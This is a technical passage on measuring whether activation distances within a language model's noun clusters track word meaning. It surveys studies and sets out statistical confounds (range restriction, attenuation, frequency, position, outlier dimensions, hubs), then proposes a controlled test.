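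Xu and colleagues gave the model a series of definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defines, and then a new definition and an arrow. For "moon", the definition could be "Earth's natural satellite". They took the next-to-last layer's activation at the final arrow, where the model is about to produce the word, rather than at the word itself. The correlation with human ratings improved as they added examples, and was 0.776 with 72 examples.

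This method avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat", but it gives the model a description of the meaning that the model would otherwise have to supply. The definitions come from WordNet, where synonyms share a single entry, and similar words may also have similar definitions. If two words in a pair had the same definition, their activations would be identical whatever the model had learnt about them. A useful control would measure how well the overlap in wording between two definitions predicts the ratings. DeConf, another set of vectors that draws on WordNet, reached only 0.513, so access to WordNet doesn't guarantee a high score.

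The result is also hard to use as evidence against the next-word view. "Cup" and "mug" are both likely next words after a definition of either object, so their similar meanings lead to similar next-token distributions. Either similarity could explain why the activations are close.

SimLex-999 tests similarity within very broad classes. Its nouns include both concrete things and abstractions, so a model could do fairly well by separating the two, as the first split of the Qwen noun cluster did. A high score therefore doesn't show that distance can rank animals by their similarity to a horse. The single correlation also combines nouns, verbs and adjectives, which may differ in average distance and average rating.

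Xu and colleagues also used human judgments from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. People had looked at pictures of three objects and chosen the odd one out. The researchers predicted each choice by finding the two objects with the closest activations and picking the third. These predictions were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and disagreement among people limits accuracy to about 67.7%, so the activations achieved 56% of the possible improvement over chance. The predictions were least accurate where people had relied on colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text alone.

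Three objects from such a varied collection will often belong to different categories. If two are animals and the third is a tool, coarse clusters are enough to find the odd one out. Scoring only the cases where all three objects share a category would show how much finer structure contributes.

### Ratings of features within a category

In a third test, Xu and colleagues compared members of the same category, using human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as how large or how dangerous animals are. For each combination, they showed the model the two extremes and asked it to rate the other members. For the size of animals, they subtracted the activation for "ant" from the activation for "whale" to get a direction, then compared every animal's activation with that direction.

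The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.817, and 48 of the 52 combinations had correlations above 0.5. The weakest correlation was for the age associated with items of clothing. The results held when the researchers excluded items with extreme values. This is strong evidence that activations can contain graded information about the members of a single category.

The researchers chose a direction for each feature and used prompts that framed the members in terms of that feature, so the result is not evidence that ordinary distance reflects this information. The activations were also taken just before the model output a rating, so animals of similar size could be close along the direction because the model was about to give them similar numbers. The result is consistent with fine meaning lying in particular directions, but it doesn't show that ordinary distance would have ranked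 the animals badly.

### A model's own judgments

Another test is whether distance predicts the model's own responses to words. Schiekiera and colleagues gave eight models two kinds of task with the same 5,000 nouns. In forced choice, the model was given a noun and up to 16 others and chose the two "most similar or closely related" to it. Over 313 trials per noun, each of the other 4,999 nouns appeared once as a candidate. In free association, the model produced five words in response to a noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times for each noun.

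The researchers counted the model's responses to each noun, gave less weight to responses that were common across nouns, and measured the similarity of two nouns by the cosine between their weighted counts. "Horse" and "donkey" would be similar if the model gave the same words for both. They then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' activations across 500,000 pairs.

Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting activations, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The forced-choice correlation reached 0.35 with each noun's activations averaged over 50 natural sentences, and 0.46 with activations taken from the task instructions. This difference is a reason not to treat any single prompt as the neutral measure of a word's position.

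The nearest neighbours give a better idea of what happens at short distances. A noun's five nearest neighbours in the activations and its five nearest in the forced-choice data overlapped by 20% on average. For the WordNet classes whose sizes Schiekiera and colleagues list, such as animals and foods, shared class membership alone would produce an overlap of at most about 9%. This suggests that the activations and the forced-choice data agree at a finer level than these classes. The agreement could still come from smaller groups, such as birds and fish, even if distance inside those groups doesn't reflect similarity of meaning.

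Schiekiera and colleagues also calculated correlations using only pairs from the same WordNet class, which is very close to a within-cluster correlation. For quantity words, the correlation was about 0.50 for both tasks. In the other 20 classes, forced choice gave higher correlations than free association, by 0.15 for animals, 0.10 for foods and 0.32 for words about cognition. Since the correlation for quantity words is no lower than the overall 0.43, the match between activations and behaviour can't come only from differences between broad classes.

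These results show that distance inside a class is related to the model's choices, but they don't show that it reflects similarity of meaning as people judge it. The forced-choice instructions also mix similarity with relatedness, since their example answer for "dog" was both "cat", which is similar, and "leash", which is only related. If the model followed that example, its choices can't be used to separate the two.

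Activations from the other seven models predicted a model's noun similarities much better than behaviour did. The average similarities from those seven had a correlation of 0.74 with the model's own. The arrangement of nouns is therefore not an accident of one training run. However, models trained on similar text could share an arrangement that depends partly on frequency or topic, so this agreement doesn't establish that the arrangement follows meaning.

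### Listing animals

When people name as many animals as they can, they tend to produce runs of related ones, such as farm animals and then sea animals. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied the same task in five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used a standard list of animal groups and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no group with the one before. Some animals belong to several groups, such as the alligator, which counts as both a reptile and a water animal. K-means can't represent this overlap because it puts each vector in one cluster.

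In four of the models, a tool called the Jacobian lens estimated how strongly an activation in an earlier layer favoured each possible word. A switch became more likely as fewer animals not yet named from the current group remained among the 25 highest-ranked words. Before a switch to water animals, the activation also increasingly favoured words such as "water".

To test whether these patterns affect the output, Leckie and colleagues added a vector for a target group to the model's activations partway through a list. In Gemma-2-9B, a vector built from the names of the group's members made the next animal come from that group in up to 68% of trials. A vector for a single label such as "water" did so in up to 45%. The model therefore uses distinctions within the category of animals when it produces a list.

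The experiment concerns what the model is about to write and didn't measure whether "shark" is closer to "dolphin" than to "horse". The groups could reflect the order in which animals appear in lists on the internet, which would fit the next-word view as well as any view about meaning. Leckie and colleagues also found a direction associated with switching groups, whichever group comes next. In Gemma-2-9B, adding it at one layer raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. Two occurrences of "dolphin" could therefore also differ for a reason unrelated to the animal, because one comes at the end of a run and the other in the middle.

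### Why correlations shrink inside a category

Correlations are usually lower inside a category than over a whole vocabulary, even if distance reflects meaning equally well in both. One reason is that the ratings cover a narrower range. "Horse" and "agreement" are far less alike than any two animals, so leaving out such pairs removes much of the variation that cosine could have predicted.

Suppose the correlation between cosine and rated similarity is 0.8 over all pairs. Squaring it shows that differences in rated similarity account for 64% of the variance in cosine, and unrelated scatter accounts for the other 36%. Now suppose the ratings inside a category have half the standard deviation, but the same relationship to cosine and the same amount of scatter. The variance accounted for by the ratings falls to a quarter, from 64 units to 16, while the scatter stays at 36. The squared correlation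 is then 16/52, and the correlation is 0.55. If the standard deviation were a fifth as large, the correlation would be 0.26.

In general, if r is the correlation over the full range and u is the ratio of the narrower standard deviation to the full one, the correlation within the narrower range is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This effect is called range restriction, and the calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. A fall in correlation from 0.8 to 0.26 would therefore not show that the model represents differences between animals less faithfully than differences between animals and abstractions, but an animal's nearest neighbours would be a less reliable guide to meaning.

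Some features vary widely even within a category. Animals range in size from ants to whales, which may be one reason Xu and colleagues found such high correlations within categories.

The second reason is noise in the measurements. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that isn't noise, and one can estimate it by measuring the same things twice and correlating the results. If the noise in the two measures is independent, it adds to their variances but not to their covariance. The expected correlation is then

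r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of distances × reliability of ratings)

This reduction is called attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32.

Reversing the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. The feature ratings that Xu and colleagues used had a median reliability of 0.954, and dividing their median correlation of 0.817 by √0.954 gives about 0.84. They report a corrected median of 0.871, which could differ from this estimate if they corrected each combination before taking the median. The correction is small either way because the ratings are so reliable.

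For activations, the noise that matters for reliability comes from the choice of sentences. Repeating the same prompt would suggest perfect reliability, because the model produces the same activation each time. With 50 sentences per word, one could average the activations separately over two sets of 25, calculate all the distances between words from each set, and correlate the two sets of distances. A correlation of r between the halves implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for all 50 sentences, so a correlation of 0.6 would imply a reliability of 0.75.

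Noise in the models' responses may also explain some of the differences that Schiekiera and colleagues found. The correlation for forced choice rose from 0.37 for the least frequent third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most frequent third, and the researchers suggest that responses to frequent words are more reliable. Free association produces many rare responses that few nouns share. Its results matched the activations better when the researchers reduced the response counts to their main patterns, as one would expect if noise had hidden part of the relationship.

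Reliability falls when the range narrows. Suppose the true variance of the ratings over all pairs is 9 and the noise variance is 1, so the reliability is 0.9. If the true variance inside a category is only 1 and the noise is unchanged, the reliability there is 0.5. If the distances have the same reliabilities as the ratings, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.45 over all pairs but as 0.25 inside the category. Correcting the 0.25 with the reliabilities for all pairs would raise it only to 0.28, so the correction has to use reliabilities estimated from pairs within the category.

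Attenuation doesn't explain every weak result. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15 only if the two reliabilities multiplied to 0.09, for example if each were 0.3. Noise in the human ratings also can't explain why decoders did worse than word2vec in Shani and colleagues' experiments, because both were compared with the same ratings. Noise in the decoders' vectors might explain some of the gap. Llama's tokenizer splits an item into 2.19 tokens on average, and averaging the static embeddings of fragments may capture little of the whole word's meaning. But Gemma's tokenizer averages only 1.65 tokens per item, and Gemma's typicality correlations were still mostly low. Shani and colleagues found no relationship between the number of tokens and their results.

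## Confounds that imitate semantic structure, and how to control for them

Confounds can make distance seem to follow meaning when it follows something else, such as spelling or the topic of a document. This can happen whenever another property affects the distances and words with similar meanings tend to share that property. Noise and a narrow range of ratings can have the opposite effect, making a real relationship between distance and meaning look weak.

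### Repeated words

Many clustering experiments use individual occurrences of words, so the nearest neighbours of an occurrence may just be other uses of the same word. Suppose a noun cluster holds 50 word types with 20 occurrences each, and the words belong to five semantic classes of ten, such as animals and tools. Suppose also that distance depends only on word identity, so occurrences of the same word lie close together but the words themselves are scattered at random. The ten nearest neighbours of any occurrence of "horse" are then all drawn from the 19 other occurrences of "horse", so same-class agreement is 100%.

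The control is to exclude other occurrences of the same word before looking for neighbours. This leaves 980 candidates, of which 180 belong to the nine other words in the class. Agreement then drops to chance, 180/980 or about 18%. Only a score above that level would suggest distance reflects class. The exclusion should also cover forms such as "Horse" and "horses".

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how closely a word's occurrences cluster in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network. In all three, two uses of the same word had a higher average cosine similarity than two random words, but the difference shrank in higher layers and almost disappeared in GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the" and "of" varied most between contexts. Clustering by shared word rather than shared meaning is therefore likely to be a worse problem in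 lower layers, and worse for nouns than for function words.

### Why many pairs are not many observations

The 10,000 neighbours in the same example, ten for each of 1,000 occurrences, are not independent, so counting each as a separate observation gives false confidence. If "horse" happens to lie next to "hammer", all 20 occurrences of "horse" may have ten occurrences of "hammer" as their neighbours, and one coincidence then produces 200 mismatches. In effect there are about 50 observations, one for each word, so chance agreement has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, and a score of 25% is only 1.2 standard deviations above chance. If all 10,000 neighbours were treated as independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.4 points and the same score would look decisive.

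Averaging each word's occurrences into one vector removes the repetition, but pairs that share a word still aren't independent. Fifty words form 1,225 pairs, and each word belongs to 49 of them. If an unusual spelling pushes "okapi" away from the other animals, all 49 of its distances increase. Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 pairs from 5,000 nouns, so each noun appeared in about 200 pairs.

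Schiekiera and colleagues held out whole words rather than pairs when they tested how well a model's behaviour predicts the similarity of its activations. If they had held out a random tenth of the pairs, each noun would have appeared in about 4,500 of the remaining pairs. A regression could then have learnt that a certain noun is close to everything and used this to predict the held-out pairs.

A shuffle test accounts for the dependence by randomly reassigning the class labels among the 50 words, giving every occurrence of a word the same new label, and recalculating the agreement. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the real score counts as evidence only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. With ratings instead of classes, the test shuffles the words' names in the ratings table and leaves the distances unchanged.

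Shuffling labels among occurrences would be a serious mistake. In the 50-word example without the exclusion, it would give about 20% agreement, making the real score of 100% look like overwhelming evidence of semantic classes. Shuffling labels among words gives 100% every time, because each occurrence's neighbours are still uses of the same word, so the test correctly finds no such evidence.

Rumbelow used a shuffle of this kind to check whether regions of activation space separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, between 2% and 23% of the harmful prompts, depending on the layer, lay in regions that contained no harmless ones. Shuffling the labels while keeping the regions fixed reduced that share to almost zero, so the size of the regions couldn't explain the separation. Rumbelow had removed duplicate prompts, so it was reasonable to shuffle the labels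 of individual prompts.

### Spelling and shared tokens

Words that share part of their spelling may share tokens, which makes their initial vectors partly identical regardless of meaning. Suppose a tokenizer splits "blueberry" into "blue" and "berry", and "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry". If the three static embeddings are equally long and at right angles to one another, the averages for the two words have a cosine of 0.5 solely because they share the "berry" token. If a researcher uses the activation at the last token instead of an average, both words start from the same vector.

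Shared spelling accounted for nearly half the clusters that Sajjad and colleagues found in some of their models. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found a related effect in BERT in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They compared pairs of sentences that used the same word, either in the same form or in different forms, such as "carry" and "carries". Pairs with the same form had higher cosines, even after the researchers controlled for the word's frequency, its number of senses, and whether it had the same meaning in both sentences.

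The simplest control is to use only single-token words and leave out pairs that share a stem, but this makes the vocabulary smaller and less varied. In *Analysis of the Semantic Vector Space Induced by a Neural Language Model*, a study of XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of BERT), Chen, Hůla and Dvořák (2022) started with 2,000 words and kept only the 43 that were single tokens and occurred between 5,700 and 6,000 times in their corpus.

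### Word frequency

*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), a paper on static embeddings, reports that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant. This can imitate semantic structure when words with similar meanings are also about equally common. For example, "dog", "cat" and "horse" are common words for domestic animals, while "okapi" and "tapir" are rare words for wild ones. A model that arranged these words by frequency alone would appear to separate domestic animals from wild ones.

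The other effect comes from the average frequency of the two words. Zhou and colleagues found that cosines in BERT are lower for frequent words. In one set of sentence pairs that shared a word, frequency alone explained 13% of the variance in cosine when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and 14% when it had different meanings. In another set, which had human ratings of similarity, frequency explained 6% of the variance for pairs of different words, and its effect was still significant after controlling for the ratings.

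These percentages are modest, but the errors for common words were large. Zhou and colleagues used a cosine threshold of 0.8 to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the threshold classified 25% of pairs as having the same meaning, while people had classified 54% that way.

One reason may be that the activations of frequent words are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took the activations of ten occurrences and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere that contained them all. This radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, but that doesn't account for the whole effect. Among the words in their first set, the number of senses explained 45% of the variance in radius, and adding frequency raised this to 58%.

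Simply adding word frequency to cosine as a predictor of human similarity ratings doesn't help much, raising the explained variance from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes discounting each vector's length according to the word's frequency before calculating the cosine, and reports that this effectively solved the problem for frequent words. Matching words on frequency, as Chen and colleagues did, is safer because it doesn't assume a particular relationship between frequency and cosine. One can then check whether the result holds in several frequency bands.

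These effects may well differ in size in current models. But the match between activations and behaviour also varied with frequency in the eight newer models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied, so we can't assume the problem has gone away.

### Finer grammar

Nouns in the same cluster can differ in grammar. "Water", "milk", "sand" and "rice" all name substances, but they are also mass nouns, which follow "much" rather than "many" and rarely take "a". A sub-cluster of these four words could therefore reflect either meaning or countability. Grammatical number causes a similar problem if some nouns occur mostly in the plural, and so does tense among verbs. In the small models that Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained, tense and the ending "-ing" were among the strongest distinctions within verbs.

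Little direct evidence shows how large this effect is inside a noun cluster in a large model. Zhou and colleagues' result for "carry" and "carries" shows that inflected forms lie further apart in BERT, but the forms differ in spelling as well as grammar.

Schiekiera and colleagues reduced their nouns to dictionary form and removed duplicates, so "dog" and "dogs" couldn't both appear in the vocabulary. Grammatical number therefore can't separate two forms of one word, but mass and count nouns can still form separate groups. A stricter test would use only singular count nouns, in sentences where they play similar grammatical roles.

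### Position in the text

The first token of a text can have a very unusual activation. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared tokens from Wikipedia text in four models. In layers 2 to 11 of two of them, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, it was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. Two words with unrelated meanings would therefore look nearly identical in these layers if both came first in their texts.

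Averaging over many sentences may not remove the effect. Suppose one dimension has a value of about 500 in first position and about 0 elsewhere. A noun that comes first in two of its 50 sentences has an average of 20 in that dimension, while a noun that never comes first has 0. If the two nouns are 5 apart across all other dimensions, their total distance is √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6. This could imitate a semantic class, since "water" and "milk" can start a sentence without an article but "hammer" usually can't.

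Researchers should therefore drop the first few positions and make sure that the words being compared occur at similar positions overall. Adding text before every sentence also keeps the target word away from the start, but the added text becomes part of the context.

### Shared documents and topics

Words from the same document can have similar activations because they share a context. If "horse" and "donkey" often come from the same articles about farming, their activations may be close for that reason alone.

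Ethayarajh measured how similar the words in a sentence are by calculating the cosine between each word's activation and the sentence's mean activation. After subtracting the average cosine between random words, the result was above 0.20 in all but one layer of ELMo and BERT, and close to zero in most layers of GPT-2. This measure exaggerates similarity because the mean includes the word itself. For example, ten equally long vectors at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 0.32 with their mean. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that Ethayarajh's results were extremely sensitive to a few outlier dimensions, so the near-zero result for GPT-2 isn't strong evidence that context has no effect in that model.

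Stock phrases and topics can produce clusters too. Chen and colleagues studied 43 words, some of which had only one meaning in a corpus with labelled senses and so made a useful control group. "Developer" had only one meaning, but its uses in the phrase "game developer" formed a separate cluster from those about software. One cluster for "tag" contained only the phrase "list by a tag". Overall, the clusters of words with several meanings were not significantly more dispersed than those of words with one. Separate clusters are therefore poor evidence of separate meanings unless they are compared with the clusters of single-meaning words.

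More recent models have the same problem. The clusters that Doimo and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B matched school subjects much better when the prompts contained solved examples, but prompts on the same subject may have shared those examples.

A basic control is to take each word from many documents and never compare two occurrences from the same one. Topic can still confound the comparison, because separate articles about farming resemble each other. A stricter control is to put every noun into the same set of sentences, such as "She was looking at the ___ again," so that the preceding text is identical for all of them. But these sentences suit some nouns better than others and provide little information about how people normally use each word.

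### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Because of this anisotropy, a high cosine alone doesn't show that two words are similar in meaning. "Horse" and "donkey" could have a cosine of 0.95 in the last layer, and that would still be lower than the average for random words. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting each layer's average cosine between random words, which makes layers easier to compare. But the correction is the same for every pair in a layer, so it can't change which words are nearest to each other or how strongly cosine correlates with similarity ratings within that layer.

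Timkey and van Schijndel traced the high cosines to a few dimensions with extreme values. In the tenth and eleventh layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. When they removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so that dimension had largely determined which pairs looked similar. In every model, these dimensions responded strongly to full stops, to the first position in the input, or to both. Setting them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affected the models' predictions.

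The researchers reached similar conclusions about Euclidean distance. Centring doesn't solve the problem here, because a dimension can still vary greatly around its mean. Suppose one of 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 each have a standard deviation of 1. On average, that one dimension accounts for 900/(900 + 767), or 54%, of the squared distance between two activations.

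Standardising solves this by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension counts equally. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it on four sets of human similarity and relatedness ratings. It brought cosine similarity closer to the ratings in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone (centring) also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary most. After standardising, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. A few outlier dimensions may therefore explain some earlier reports that meaning fades near the output.

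These figures come from models released by 2019. Because of these findings, Schiekiera et al. and Rumbelow centre the activations of much newer models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, but centring them doesn't show how strong the effect is in those models. A within-cluster study should report its result with raw, centred and standardised activations, and list the dimensions that contribute most to the distances.

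### Hubs

A hub is a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. If we list the ten nearest neighbours of every point, the average point appears in ten lists, but a hub may appear in hundreds.

Hubs arise because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal. If points follow a standard normal distribution in 300 dimensions, most pairs are about √600, or 24.5, apart. A point at the centre would be about √300, or 17.3, from each of the others, so it would be the nearest neighbour of practically all of them. Points slightly nearer the centre than most also tend to be the nearest neighbours of more points than usual, though the effect is weaker. Rumbelow encountered a similar problem when representing regions of activations by their running means. Some regions drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data, which is one reason Rumbelow's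 method uses fixed activations instead.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and compared the last-layer activations at the end of each passage. They counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. These are the results for one collection:

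| Model | Hubs, Euclidean distance | Most lists for one hub | Hubs after scaling to length 1 | Most lists for one hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |

In Pythia, hubs made up 0.8% of the passages but filled about 15% of the places in the neighbour lists. In Llama, they filled only about 2%. In the examples the researchers inspected, the hubs mostly had little connection in meaning to the passages around them. Hubs were a bigger problem among the output vectors. In Llama, one token was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others, and the top hubs were mostly strings of symbols or spaces.

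Hubs, which are words that are the nearest neighbour of many others, can imitate semantic structure when the classes differ in size. Suppose a cluster has 50 nouns, of which 30 name artefacts and the rest form four classes of five. If each noun's nearest neighbour were random, it would belong to the same class 39% of the time. But if one artefact noun is the nearest neighbour of all 49 others, 29 of them (59%) match its class. Shuffling the labels among the words shows that this score can arise without semantic structure, because the hub gets the artefact label in 60% of shuffles and the score is then 59% again.

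Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs when comparing activations, and list several methods. One of them, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the cosine with

s(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r is a word's average cosine with its own nearest neighbours. Suppose "horse" has a cosine of 0.80 with a hub and 0.75 with "donkey", and r is 0.70 for "horse", 0.80 for the hub and 0.60 for "donkey". The corrected similarity is 0.10 for the hub and 0.20 for "donkey", so "donkey" becomes the nearer neighbour.

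The same correction would be inappropriate for a model's next-token predictions. These also have hubs, such as "the" and the comma, but those tokens are so common that they are sensible guesses. On the collection in the table, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. Because of these hubs, though, two words can share several of their ten most likely next tokens without having anything in particular in common.

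### Untrained models as a baseline

Structure that appears in a network with random weights can't be the result of training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this to check a common way of evaluating sparse autoencoders. A language model describes each latent based on examples of text where the latent is active, then uses the description to judge whether the latent is active in new examples. If the judgments are accurate, the latent seems to represent something meaningful.

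Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four other versions of each model. The first was the model before any training. The second had random numbers of similar size in place of every weight, including the static embeddings. The third had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The fourth kept the trained layers but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred.

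In the larger models, latents from the first three altered versions often scored about as well as those from the trained model. Only those from the fourth, in which a token had no consistent identity, scored close to chance. Latents from the random models tended to be active on just one or a few tokens, so they were easy to describe. In the trained models, latents became less specific to particular tokens in later layers, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

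A judge could find clusters from an untrained model coherent merely because each one repeats the same few tokens. Excluding repeated words makes this baseline more informative. With random static embeddings, "horse" and "donkey" start out unrelated, so any remaining match between distance and meaning must come from shared tokens, position or context.

In the version with trained embeddings, the random layers can roughly preserve similarities among their input vectors, so "horse" and "donkey" may stay close if their static embeddings were close. Comparing this version with the trained model shows how much the trained layers add beyond the embeddings.

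Comparing a trained model with an untrained one doesn't control for confounds that training creates. In Pythia, Nielsen and colleagues found no hubs among the passages in the table's collection after 512 training steps, but 324 after 16,000 steps and 484 after 64,000. Word frequency may also affect distance only after training, since an untrained model has no information about which words are common. So when a trained model beats an untrained one, part of its advantage may come from frequency or hubs.

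### A complete controlled test

The following test combines these controls for a cluster of concrete nouns:

1. Run k-means on activations from one set of documents and keep the centroids fixed. Use a second set for everything else, so that the same chance variation can't affect both the clusters and the distances.
2. Assign nouns to clusters using the second set, and choose 200 that mostly fall in one cluster. All should be singular count nouns and single tokens, with similar frequencies and no shared stems.
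3. Take 50 sentences for each noun, each from a different document. No document should supply sentences for two nouns, which means using 10,000 documents. Leave out occurrences near the start of a text and match the nouns on position.
4. Standardise the activations with means and standard deviations from the first set, then average them for each noun. The result is one vector per noun, with no same-word or same-document pairs.
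5. Calculate the distances for all 19,900 pairs and correlate them with human similarity judgments that don't come from text. The judgments of pictures in the THINGS collection are a good source. Ratings from another language model would be a poor one, because both models could have learnt the same accidents of written English.
6. Shuffle the nouns' names in the table of judgments several thousand times, exchanging only nouns of similar frequency, and compare the real correlation with the shuffled ones.
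7. Count the hubs and repeat the analysis with a correction for them.
8. Repeat everything on two random versions of the model, one with random embeddings and one with trained embeddings, using the same nouns and sentences.

Suppose the correlation between distance and judged similarity is −0.30 in the trained model, −0.03 in a model with all its weights random, and −0.20 in a model where only the layers are random. If nearly all the correlations from shuffled data are weaker than −0.30, distance reflects similarity inside this cluster. The −0.20 would suggest that much of this structure was already in the static embeddings. If the fully random model also reached −0.30, the result would probably come from the tokens or the sentences.

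### Controls that can remove meaning

Excluding repeated words, separating documents, matching positions and shuffling by word remove hardly any meaning. Other controls can remove part of what the study is meant to measure.

Controlling for these confounds can also remove real similarity of meaning. Words often share a stem or another part because their meanings are related, as with "teach" and "teacher" or "blueberry" and "strawberry". Topic is also part of a word's use. According to the distributional hypothesis, "horse" and "donkey" are similar in meaning partly because both occur in texts about farming. If the correlation disappears only after one controls for topic, distance may still reflect relatedness. Correcting for hubs can increase the distance between a general word such as "animal" and other words, even though it may be close in meaning to many of them.

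Removing the directions with the most variation is especially risky inside a cluster. Timkey and van Schijndel tested a method that deletes the top seven, and it generally improved the match with ratings across their whole vocabulary. But in the noun cluster from Qwen, the direction with the most variation seems to have separated physical things from abstract ones, so deleting it would have removed the cluster's clearest semantic distinction. Standardising is milder, but it also shrinks any dimension that varies a lot, whether or not the variation is meaningful.

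Statistics alone can't always tell a confound from the meaning it accompanies. Suppose the correlation between closeness and rated similarity is 0.40 in a cluster that mixes mass and count nouns. Whether two nouns have the same countability correlates 0.50 with closeness and 0.60 with rated similarity. Controlling for countability gives a partial correlation of

(0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.60²)] ≈ 0.14

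The fall from 0.40 to 0.14 could mean that the model arranges nouns by grammar, and that names of substances are close only because they are mass nouns. But the correlations would be the same if the model instead arranged nouns by what they name.

Words that are similar in meaning but differ in grammar can help show which of the two explains distance within a cluster. "Gravel" is a mass noun and "pebble" is a count noun, but they name similar things. If "gravel" is nearer to "milk", another mass noun, than to "pebble", grammar is probably responsible. If it is nearer to "pebble", countability can't be the reason, and controlling for countability across the whole cluster would probably remove some real meaning.
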